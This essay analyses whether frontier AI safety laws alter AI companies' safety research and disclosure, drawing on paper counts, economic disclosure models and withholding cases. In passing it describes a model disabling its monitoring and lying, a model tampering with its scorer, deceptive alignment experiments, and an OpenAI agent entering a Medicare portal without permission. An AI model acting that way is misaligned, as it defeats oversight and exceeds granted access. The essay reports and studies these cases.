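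A company can also publish more safety papers while safety becomes a smaller part of its research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a January blog post, used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, even though Anthropic's count of safety publications in the table nearly doubled in 2025. One explanation the post offers is that Anthropic's other publications may have grown faster. Titles are weak evidence, and posts on a company's front page aren't directly comparable to entries in an index of papers.

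Neither Strauss and colleagues nor the Future of Life Institute counted system cards, which are among the few research documents the laws directly require. Their counts also miss any findings that companies don't publish.

### Staff and computing power

Figures on staff are even scarcer. Olson (2026) roughly estimated how many people at the leading companies work on safety in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, the total was about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three.

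*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that 604 people worked full-time on technical safety. This doesn't show whether safety research at the covered companies has changed, because the estimate is for the whole field, including research institutes, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

The companies could show whether their safety research has changed, but they mostly don't. When the Future of Life Institute asked how many technical staff they had on safety teams, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving numbers. Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a figure, "10+", for a team working on immediate product safety.

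Job advertisements may eventually help show whether the companies' safety research has changed. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a collection of databases, includes a daily archive of openings at Anthropic and OpenAI. But Epoch AI warns elsewhere that a posting describes someone the company wants to hire, and that a team with 20 openings could be large or brand new.

Headcount is also becoming a poor measure of research effort. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that AI agents led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. A safety team could therefore run far more experiments in late 2026 than a year earlier without hiring anyone.

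Computing power might be a better measure, but no company in these sources reports how much it devotes to safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a hypothetical laboratory that starts with 50% of its computing power on making models more capable, 5% on safety and 45% on serving customers. Gan then asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from the share used to serve customers or from capability research.

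In Gan's main scenario, raising the share of computing power spent on safety from 5% to 14.8% by taking it from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Both the 5% and the 75% are assumptions. The real safety share matters for policy because Gan's answer about where the extra computing power should come from depends partly on it. In the main scenario, taking it from customers is the smaller sacrifice if they would get more than 63.5% of computing power once the most advanced model is finished. If the laboratory starts with 18% on safety, that threshold rises to 91%.

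Gan also cites Anthropic's registration statement, a document companies file before selling shares to the public. It implies that at most 38% of the company's spending on computing served paying customers in 2025, and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest covered model development, internal use, free users and research, including safety research, whose share could have risen or fallen.

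Outside estimates have the same problem. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the computing power that five developers use for research and development and for running models, and safety work would fall within those categories. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its total capacity over time. In 2023 OpenAI also pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems over four years, but the pledge doesn't show how much the company used.

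### Frameworks and system cards

The clearest signs of the laws' influence are in the wording of the companies' safety frameworks. By June 2026 Anthropic had written a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework". In its April 2026 framework, Meta promises to regularly assess catastrophic risk from internal use of its models and give the authorities summaries, which closely matches a duty in SB 53. Google DeepMind added manipulation, misalignment and internal use to its framework, each of which companies are expected to address under the Code or SB 53.

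New wording in a company's safety framework doesn't prove that its research has changed, and companies were already revising their frameworks before SB 53 took effect. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. As of June 2026, OpenAI's current framework dated from April 2025 and xAI's from August 2025.

Some commitments also became weaker. Anthropic's original policy required it to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models, but its 2026 policy requires it to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead over competitors. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported these findings and suggested that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had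 a durable replacement.

Anthropic's stated reason was competition. It said the risk depends on what several developers do, so stopping alone could be counterproductive. The prospect of enforcement may also have mattered, but it is impossible to tell from the published text how much.

Expert grades show no clear improvement either. The Future of Life Institute's previous *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out in December, just before SB 53 took effect. By July 2026, Meta had risen from D to D+, OpenAI had fallen from C+ to C, and xAI had fallen from D to F. Anthropic stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind at C. Of the three Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud stayed at D-, while DeepSeek and Z.ai fell.

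These grades average a small panel's opinions and cover much more than research. The July edition also added measures for safety incidents and military use, which could lower a grade even if a company's research improved. OpenAI's drop may mean very little, because its score of 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. A comparison would be more informative if Stelling and colleagues scored the 2026 frameworks with their more detailed method.

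There is a baseline for the content of system cards but no later study to compare it with. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, a category that includes system cards, in the month before SB 53 took effect. More than 90% covered technical topics, while often fewer than half covered safety-critical ones. The largest developers' cards covered safety much more thoroughly. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 already discussed biological risk, cybersecurity and deception, and Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 included interpretability studies. That left SB 53 little to improve in such cards, so its effect might be easier to see at companies that used to publish less.

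### Other explanations for a change

A before-and-after comparison could start from the EU Code in August 2025, SB 53 in January 2026, the scheduled EU enforcement in August 2026 or the RAISE Act in January 2027. The Future of Life Institute's paper count ends on May 31, 2026, so it covers only the first two dates, and only five months after SB 53. Research takes time, so some papers from early 2026 must have begun before SB 53 applied. Companies could also have prepared early, since they commented on drafts of the EU Code and knew by September 2025 that SB 53 was coming. If they did, part of the effect would fall in the "before" period and the change would look smaller.

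The models also became much more capable. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. A company with a model like that has good reason to study cyber risk whether or not a law requires it.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend another model, Fable 5, within days of its release. The department used export controls, which are separate from the state laws on frontier AI. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths they say chatbots encouraged, which gives both companies a reason to study how chatbots affect vulnerable users. Anthropic's preparations to sell shares led it to disclose more about its spending and may have made it more careful about risk.

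Most of these pressures would increase safety research, but competition could reduce it by drawing people and computing power into the next product. Competition could also make companies publish less of what they find. The laws' effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the change in the counts, or even in the opposite direction.

### Comparing covered and uncovered companies

Economists often deal with this problem using a method called difference in differences, which compares the change in a group that a law covers with the change in a group it doesn't. If both groups face the same pressures apart from the law, subtracting the second change from the first gives the law's effect.

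The paper counts allow a crude version. Treat the five American companies as covered and the three Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, as uncovered. (Mistral is European and faces the EU's rules, so leave it out.) At the annual rate for January to May, the covered companies' average rose from 7.8 papers in 2025 to 11.0 in 2026. The uncovered companies' average went from 0.7 to 0.8. The estimated effect is

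(11.0 − 7.8) − (0.8 − 0.7) = 3.1 papers per company per year.

This looks like a substantial effect until one runs the same calculation for 2023 and 2024, before any of these duties applied. The covered companies' average rose from 4.4 to 7.8, and the uncovered companies' from 0 to 0.3:

(7.8 − 4.4) − (0.3 − 0) = 3.1.

The method produces an equally large "effect" in a year without a law. The two groups were evidently following different trends already, and the calculation can't separate a law's effect from the faster growth of the American companies.

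The result also depends heavily on individual companies: without Google DeepMind and Meta, the 2026 estimate falls from 3.1 to 0.6. Counting more papers wouldn't solve this, because one management decision can change all of a company's papers. For judging a law, the sample is closer to eight companies than to a hundred papers, and there is no obvious way to enlarge it, since the laws deliberately cover nearly every frontier company.

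Regulation also affects the comparison group to some degree. A Chinese company that trains a large enough model could meet the same thresholds, and China has its own AI rules. Research also spreads between companies. Suppose SB 53 leads each covered company to publish four more papers a year, and the methods in those papers help each uncovered company publish one more. The comparison would then show an effect of three papers instead of the true four. If covered companies instead hired researchers away from uncovered ones, so that each uncovered company published one fewer paper, the comparison would show an effect of five.

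Comparing topics within the same companies might work better. This would largely control for pressures that raise all of a company's safety research, such as a larger budget. Manipulation is a good topic to compare because the EU Code requires tests for it and SB 53 does not. Google DeepMind signed the Code and added manipulation to its framework. Meta declined to sign. It ran more evaluations than before, but the Future of Life Institute noted that they left out manipulation. This is what one would expect if the Code had an effect, but the evidence covers only two companies, and a company that already planned to study manipulation would have had less reason to refuse to sign.

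## When does a duty to report make a company investigate less?

A reporting law can give a company a reason to skip a test, because nobody can make it report a flaw it never found. Counts of papers and evaluations leave out these skipped tests. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) use an economic model to show that, unless companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, a duty to disclose makes research less valuable to them, and the public is sometimes worse off as a result.

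### What buyers infer from silence

Each company in the model sells a different product that may harm its buyers. At first nobody knows how harmful each product is, though everyone knows the average harm and how much it varies across products. A company can pay for research that reveals the expected harm from its product. This research costs some companies more than others, and buyers can't see what it costs or whether a company has done it. Buyers purchase a product if it is worth more to them than its price plus the harm they expect, so good news about harm raises a company's profits and bad news lowers them.

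Polinsky and Shavell compare mandatory disclosure, which requires a company that has done the research to publish the result, with voluntary disclosure, which lets it say nothing. They assume that the state can at least sometimes find out whether a company has a result, because it can compel people to testify. A company that has done no research can't prove to buyers that it has no result, because a private auditor could never be sure that none existed.

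If disclosure is mandatory, buyers take silence to mean that the company did no research, and they expect average harm. If disclosure is voluntary, a silent company may have done no research or may be hiding a bad result. Let H be the average harm across all products and S the harm buyers expect from a silent company. Then

S = qH + (1 − q)B,

where q is the share of silent companies that did no research and B is the average harm from the products of companies that are hiding a result. S is higher than H, so silence costs a company something. But S is lower than B, so a company with a very bad result still does better by keeping quiet.

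In an earlier model by the economist Sanford Grossman, every company knows the quality of its product, and all of them end up disclosing it. The best of the silent companies always gains by disclosing, then the next best, until none are silent. Polinsky and Shavell get a different result because some of the silent companies in their model don't know the quality of their products, and companies with bad results can hide among them.

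Companies have more incentive to do research when they are allowed to keep the results private. They can hide bad results, and they can publish good ones to remove the suspicion they would attract by doing no research, since outsiders can't tell whether a silent company is hiding something. Mandatory disclosure removes both incentives, so fewer companies do the research. The public then misses some good results as well as bad ones.

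Polinsky and Shavell give two numerical examples, and each rule does better in one of them. In both, 90% of buyers value the product at 5 and the rest at 7, the harm is either 4 or 6, and production is free. Research costs 0.2 for half the companies and 1 for the others.

| | Value of research to a company | Who does research | Social welfare per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of products are the safer kind, mandatory disclosure | 0.22 | The cheaper half | 0.79 |
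| 80% of products are the safer kind, voluntary disclosure | 0.53 | The cheaper half | 0.70 |
| 25% of products are the safer kind, mandatory disclosure | 0.175 | Nobody | 0.150 |
| 25% of products are the safer kind, voluntary disclosure | 0.218 | The cheaper half | 0.163 |

Social welfare here means what buyers get from the products, minus the harm and the cost of the research. When most products are safe, the same companies do research whether or not disclosure is mandatory. Mandatory disclosure is then better because buyers also learn the bad results. When most products are dangerous, the duty to disclose lowers the value of research to just below its cost of 0.2, so no company does any.

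The choice of rule affects only research whose cost falls between the two values. If the cheaper research in the second case had cost 0.17, half the companies would have done it under either rule, and if it had cost 0.25, none would have. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition for when each rule is better.

### Who pays for the harm

So far, the companies in the model have paid nothing for the harm they cause. Adding a negligence rule doesn't change the results, because buyers still bear the harm. Under this rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so the companies take exactly the required care and never pay.

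Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers are fully compensated, so they don't care about the risk and mandatory disclosure makes no difference. The company still wants to know how dangerous its product is, because the price has to cover the compensation. If buyers can protect themselves, for instance by taking a drug with food, the company also has a reason to publish bad news, provided that courts can deny compensation to careless buyers.

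American AI developers already have a duty of reasonable care under ordinary tort law, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, which puts them closer to the negligence case. But Polinsky and Shavell assume that a company decides how careful to be before it learns how dangerous its product is. An AI developer can find a flaw first and still release the model. Its own test report could then help a plaintiff prove negligence, which is another reason not to test. A court might, however, treat the failure to test as negligent in itself.

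Strict liability is also less reassuring for catastrophic risks than in the model, because a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns. Many victims of an AI-assisted attack would not be the developer's customers, so an AI company may have less to fear from its customers' reaction to bad news than from regulators, courts and the press.

An earlier version of the paper, Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2006), also assumes that each company is a monopolist, because companies selling identical products would each wait for someone else to pay for the research. AI models from different companies are similar enough that a finding about one often applies to others, so companies may do too little alignment research whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary.

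### A simplified example

The following invented numbers leave out prices and buyers' inferences, but they show how the incentives work. A safety test costs a company 2 and has a 20% chance of finding a flaw. A clean result earns the company 5, a disclosed flaw costs it 30, and a company that doesn't test gets nothing. If the company may keep quiet about a flaw, testing is worth

0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2.

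If it must disclose the flaw, testing is worth

0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30 − 2 = −4,

so it doesn't test.

Suppose the company can also repair any flaw it finds, and that a repair is worth 25 because it prevents an expensive accident. This adds 0.2 × 25 = 5 to the value of testing, which is now worth a net 1 even with the duty to disclose, so the company again chooses to test. The duty still rules out some more expensive tests, because the company would pay up to 9 for a test if it could keep the result quiet but only up to 3 if it had to disclose it.

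A company's own suspicions also affect whether it tests. If p is the chance of a flaw and the company can repair what it finds, testing is worth 3 + 20p when silence is allowed and 3 − 10p when disclosure is required. As its suspicion grows, a company has more reason to test if it can keep quiet, but less if it must disclose. Under a duty to disclose, it stops testing once it thinks the chance of a flaw is above 30%. With these numbers, the duty discourages testing most where a test would be most useful. The pattern reverses only if a repair is worth more than 35. The companies in Polinsky and Shavell's model have no such suspicions at the start, but Polinsky and Shavell write that adding them would not change the main conclusion.

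In their model, research under mandatory disclosure always has some value before subtracting its cost, because a company that knows its product's risk can set a better price. The simplified example is harsher in this respect, because without repair, publishing results costs the company 6 on average and brings in only 4. Buyers reacting sensibly to the news would not cause that loss without something more, such as lawsuits, stricter regulation or alarmist press coverage. A reporting duty is therefore most likely to stop an AI company from testing if disclosure has large costs of this kind.

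If the law requires testing and the expected penalty for skipping the test is above 4, even a company that can't repair its flaws will test, because it loses only 4 by testing. But the company can still choose how thoroughly to test. Suppose it could run a weak test that costs 0.5 and that outsiders can't tell from the thorough one. The weak test catches only a quarter of flaws, so it finds one 5% of the time.

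| | Thorough test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Silence allowed, no repair | 2 | 4.25 |
| Disclosure required, no repair | −4 | 2.75 |
| Silence allowed, repair possible | 7 | 5.5 |
| Disclosure required, repair possible | 1 | 4 |

A company that can repair flaws prefers the thorough test if it may keep the results private and the weak test if it must disclose them. A law that required both testing and disclosure could therefore lead companies to run many weak tests. The remedy is to help outsiders recognise weak tests. If they did, and a clean result from the weak test earned only 1, that test would be worth 0.2 in the bottom row and the company would choose the thorough one.

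Polinsky and Shavell point out that if the government could regulate research perfectly, it could require disclosure without any loss. In practice, regulators know too little to specify every useful test. Polinsky and Shavell cite American rules under which bicycle makers had to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but did not have to test them with a heavier rider or test how long the brake cables would last. Mattress makers had to expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes but did not have to test whether the smoke was toxic.

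The EU Code comes closer to a full duty to test than SB 53, which lets a company choose its own tests. On this reasoning, weak tests should be a bigger problem in California than in Europe, except where a company has promised thorough tests in its own framework. This remains a prediction, because no study appears to have compared how thorough tests are under the two sets of rules.

### Laws triggered by a dangerous finding

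A company has the strongest incentive not to investigate when a bad result would bring it under a law that would otherwise not apply to it. For example, a law could cover any developer whose model has a dangerous property, such as a strong tendency to deceive people, instead of relying on a proxy such as computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a law would create "quite perverse incentives" for developers not to investigate or disclose these properties. They consider this especially harmful because the public currently relies on the large developers to find out what the newest systems can do and what risks they pose.

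In the simplified example, the law's trigger can determine whether testing is worthwhile. Suppose a disclosed flaw costs the company 30, of which 22 is the expense of becoming regulated and 8 is bad publicity. If the law covers the company whatever it finds, the company pays the 22 whether or not it tests. Testing without any repair is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 8 − 2 = 0.4, compared with −4 if the law covers the company only once it discloses a flaw.

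Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that anyone could define the dangerous properties well enough. Some experiments suggest that a model might deceive its developer to avoid losing its original goals in training, but researchers disagree about whether this predicts behaviour in real use. Such properties would probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure and may still be changing. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede in a note that it might be reasonable to regulate any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, if legislators draft the trigger cautiously. Developers would have less incentive to avoid testing for a capability that users are bound to notice, because skipping the tests wouldn't hide it.

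The three state laws use computing power and revenue to decide which companies they cover, so a company can't avoid coverage by investigating less. But it can still have a reason to test less if its own safety framework uses test results to decide which safeguards it must apply. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for filters on dangerous requests, controls on trusted users' access and stronger security. These safeguards cost money and can annoy customers, so a company with a similar policy could delay them by testing less thoroughly. It could remove that temptation by applying them as a precaution.

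Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered companies could regularly report whether they have discovered major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies, and which tests they used to look for them. Polinsky and Shavell's model implies that the list of tests is the more valuable part. Silence protects a company only while outsiders can't tell whether it has no results or is hiding them, and a list of its tests would let them tell. The list would need enough detail to show how thoroughly the company looked.

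### Deception inside and outside a test

SB 53's deception clause makes some deceptive behaviour by a model a critical safety incident, but it exempts deception in some tests. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, the clause covers only deception "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

Suppose researchers give a model a coding task and the ability to turn off its monitoring software, to see whether it will do so and lie about it. If it does, the company has no incident to report, but it may have to report the same behavior within 15 days if it happens while the model is helping an engineer with ordinary work. Without this exception for tests, every test that elicited the behavior could become a reportable incident, and companies would have a reason to run fewer of them. Large developers must still publish summaries of their risk assessments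 with each new model, so the exception doesn't keep the results entirely secret.

The exception for tests designed to elicit deception may not cover a model that deceives its developer in a test of something else. For example, a model taking a test of programming skill might tamper with the scoring software and then deny it. A cautious company could respond by describing all its tests as partly designed to elicit deception, which would protect the research but make the exception much broader.

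Monitoring of real use gets no protection. Kodama and Chen quote the rule that the 15 days start when the company discovers the incident. A company that rarely checks what its models do internally will discover few incidents and have little to report. This is unfortunate for alignment research, because behaviour in real use is often better evidence than behaviour in a staged test, particularly if a model can distinguish between them.

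The effect is probably small, though. The reports are confidential, so disclosing a problem harms the company much less than in the example. A company also has strong reasons of its own to catch a model that is undermining its controls, so it benefits greatly from fixing the problem.

California's legislators also amended the bill so that certain kinds of critical safety incident count only if they result in harm, according to a California Legislature analysis. A company that discovers it briefly lost control of a model, with no injuries, therefore has no duty to report it under the clause on loss of control. The company has less reason to avoid looking for near misses, but the state also learns less about them, which is the same trade-off as in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

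### Specific promises are easier to break

Making safety frameworks enforceable could also lead companies to promise less testing. Suppose a company promises to run a named test on every new model and to delay release if the score passes a stated limit. The attorney general can easily prove a breach of this promise. A promise to assess risks by appropriate methods is much harder to break. Kodama and Chen note that California law protects any employee in the state who reports a violation of the company's published safety policy, so staff can also check whether the company keeps a specific promise and report it if it doesn't.

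SB 53 does little to prevent vague safety plans. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill set no particular standards for them.

Anthropic's policy contains some of the cautious language one would expect from a company worried about enforcement. It describes the goals in the company's safety roadmap as "not hard commitments" but public goals that Anthropic will grade itself against. It separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It also leaves the requirements of laws such as SB 53 to separate compliance frameworks.

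But Anthropic gives other reasons for this caution in the policy. One is competition, which was also its reason for weakening its pledge to pause. Another is that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The wording also doesn't fit the legal explanation very well. If fear of penalties were the main cause, the compliance framework should have become vague while the voluntary policy stayed firm, because breaking a voluntary promise carries less legal risk. It still carries some, since SB 53 also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

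New York's RAISE Act may provide better evidence from January 2027, because it requires companies to describe their methods in detail. If the same company makes more specific promises in New York than it did in California, the wording of the law probably matters. But more specific promises could also discourage testing. If a company must delay a release when its model gets a particular score, it has a reason to avoid the test that might produce that score.

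### Thresholds based on expected progress

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its safety threshold for AI's ability to speed up AI research. It did not rely on a test result to reach that conclusion. A company could meet the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It could also meet it if it were to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, with automation of research as a plausible cause of much of the increase. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, which multiplies the total by 9, so a year at twice the rate would multiply it by 81.

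In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 10 as it prepared to sell shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of the filing. In the first, from October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the second, it added that this had already occurred. The day before the third was filed, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. The card and the third filing can both be true, because the card covers a single model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research.

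Anthropic couldn't have stayed below this threshold just by skipping an evaluation of Mythos 5.2. A threshold based on expectations also allows a company to act sooner, since benchmark scores reflect research it has already done. Meeting the threshold matters for alignment research because the policy links it to Anthropic's plans to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and systematically assess its models' alignment, partly by studying their internal workings.

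The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the forecast. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to the full report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic kept METR from publishing some material, including Anthropic's forecasts for future models. A company could adjust its forecasts to meet such a threshold earlier or later, and the public couldn't tell.

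The announcement is weak evidence about the effect of regulation. The policy is voluntary, and *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes a 2024 version that already used the words "observed or projected", a year before California enacted SB 53. Rapid progress may also be good news for a company about to sell shares, so the finding was not a typical unwelcome one.

Companies could also set limits using a measurement that they need for other purposes. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A company would not cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Researchers already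 use loss to forecast how strong a model will be, so a company that stopped measuring it to avoid a limit would harm its own work. But loss doesn't measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that a complete system would have to make up for the drawbacks of using loss.

### The chemical-reporting amnesty of 1991

Some American chemical companies said that a reporting duty discouraged them from investigating. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* explains that Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to immediately report new information indicating that a chemical presents a "substantial risk" to health or the environment. By 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was trying to obtain studies that companies should already have reported. In a notice published on February 1 of that year, EPA (1991) reported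 that some companies had complained that the agency's very high penalties discouraged them from auditing their past studies and reporting what they found.

EPA defended its interpretation of the law but offered a one-time voluntary programme to encourage companies to search their files. In April, it adjusted the timetable. Companies with many records could ask for more time, but the agency would look unfavourably on any that had sent in nothing by November 29, 1991. It urged them to submit studies as they found them rather than wait for the end of the audit.

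The companies' complaint follows the same logic as the simplified example. An old file might contain a reportable study, and so reveal a violation that had gone on for years, which made a company safer not looking at its old files. The complaint should be treated with some caution because the companies stood to gain from lower penalties.

The amnesty is evidence that companies withheld studies they had already done, in some cases perhaps through simple neglect. They avoided reading through those studies again, but that isn't evidence that they avoided doing research. To show that section 8(e) reduced research, one would need something like a fall in the number of new toxicity studies after the duty took effect, compared with similar research it didn't cover.

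## Do AI companies hold back safety findings because of regulation?

Like the chemical companies, AI companies keep some safety findings to themselves, but there is little evidence that regulation is the reason. Current and former staff mostly blame competition and concern for their company's reputation. The only account that cites regulation is second-hand and from before any of the frontier AI laws took effect.

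A company can also share information with one audience and not another. It might report an incident to a state office in confidence and publish nothing, or publish a general account without naming the organisations involved. The table lists the most direct evidence first.

| Evidence | Kept from | Stated reason | How direct it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late safety reports on new models at Google and OpenAI | The public | Google said its report was coming | Anyone could see the delay, but not the motive |
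| An OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal | The Australian government | OpenAI wanted to finish investigating | Official emails and OpenAI's own account |
| A Claude model's false tip to the police | Philadelphia police | Unclear | Dates from Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind's limits on publication | The public and rivals | Competition | Seven current and former scientists, through one newspaper |
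| Unpublished safety work at OpenAI | The public | Varies | One named former employee and some unnamed ones |
| Lawyers discouraging any mention of catastrophic risk | The public | Public opinion and expected regulation | Unnamed staff at unnamed companies, through a consultancy |

### Google DeepMind's publication limits

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the company had added stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its competitive edge. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish.

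Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to the scientists, DeepMind had held back research that made Google's models look weaker and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems to avoid appearing hostile. A vulnerability in any company's model is a safety finding, so this is fairly good evidence that DeepMind withheld safety findings from the public. It doesn't show whether DeepMind warned the other companies privately.

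DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to DeepMind's merger with Google Brain in 2023, after which products took priority over science.

Fear of regulation could lead to some of the same decisions. Even a paper about a rival's flaws might encourage lawmakers to pass rules that also cover Google. But the scientists gave competition as the reason, and the Financial Times reported the limits before the European Commission had published its Code or California had enacted SB 53.

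The limits do not ban safety research, and DeepMind still published papers on extreme risks in 2025, though fewer than in 2023, by the Future of Life Institute's count. This drop fits what the scientists said, but it was small and could have many other causes. Other companies have also become more secretive. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reported in January 2026 that companies were withholding research they might otherwise have shared.

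### What staff at other companies say

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher there said it had become harder to get permission to publish, especially for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution. But another former employee said OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, had mostly been free to publish before the company disbanded it. Two Anthropic researchers said that they, too, were mostly free to publish, and that teams weigh how useful a paper would be against the work of writing it up.

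All of these people except French-Owen spoke anonymously, and none of them blamed regulation. Their accounts suggest that a lot of research stays unpublished for dull reasons, such as nobody having time to turn a small result into a paper.

If companies prefer to publish problems they have solved, they could mislead outsiders even if nobody meant to hide anything. Suppose a company finds 40 problems in its models and solves 10. It publishes 9 of the solved problems and 9 of the 30 unsolved ones. Outsiders then read about 18 problems, half of them solved, when the company has solved only a quarter of the problems it found. This bias would matter for alignment research because many of the most useful findings are problems that nobody can fix yet.

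### Lawyers and catastrophic risk

The claim that regulation affects what companies publish comes from Gladstone, a consultancy that surveyed advanced AI for the US State Department. Researchers at large American technology companies told Gladstone that worries about public opinion heavily influenced decisions about releasing new models and investing in safety. The companies were particularly worried about government responses that could hurt their existing revenue. Some people suggested that these worries directly shaped what the companies published, especially on safety.

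Gladstone also heard concerns that legal teams were preventing researchers from mentioning catastrophic risks in papers and other public statements. It doesn't confirm any case or say why the lawyers objected, so its account doesn't prove that lawyers censored research to avoid regulation, though later retellings can make it sound that way. The lawyers may have been thinking about lawsuits, since a plaintiff could use a paper in which a company admits that its technology could be catastrophic.

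It is also hard to tell how common the practice was. Gladstone's team spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to TIME. It shared some employees' concerns without naming the employees or their companies, and the four companies did not immediately respond to TIME's requests for comment. Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, described the project as a clearing house for researchers who doubted that their organisations were on course to avoid catastrophe. People with such doubts were probably more likely both to talk to Gladstone and to have clashed with a legal department.

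Lawyers at large AI developers can no longer keep catastrophic risk out of public documents altogether, because California requires these companies to publish a framework on it. The lawyers can still influence how researchers write about the subject.

### Late safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, although it had promised governments that it would publish safety information. A spokesperson said on April 2 that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later Google had still not published a model card (Fortune, 2025). Earlier that year, OpenAI published its system card for Deep Research weeks after launching the product. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British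 lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

If Google had finished its tests, as it said, it withheld the results from the public for a while. The simplest explanation is that Google was in a hurry to release the model and the report took longer to write. Fear of regulation is a less convincing explanation, because breaking a public promise gives lawmakers a reason to replace it with a law.

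A similar delay in 2026 could violate SB 53, whereas in 2025 it only broke a promise. The law should have its clearest effect on this kind of withholding, and the effect would be easy to measure by comparing the gap between each model's release and its safety report before and after January 2026. No one appears to have published that comparison.

### Two public bodies that found out late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal without permission. OpenAI told the government in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

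Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government released in November. The breach happened on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for at least 29 of the 83 days before it sent that email, and apparently hadn't noticed it for most or all of the other 54.

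According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the Australians a full report, and admitted it should have told them sooner what it knew. That explanation could well be true, but it doesn't justify the delay on security grounds, because Services Australia couldn't fix a weakness it didn't know about. Security can justify not telling the public until the owner has repaired a system, but the owner should hear straight away.

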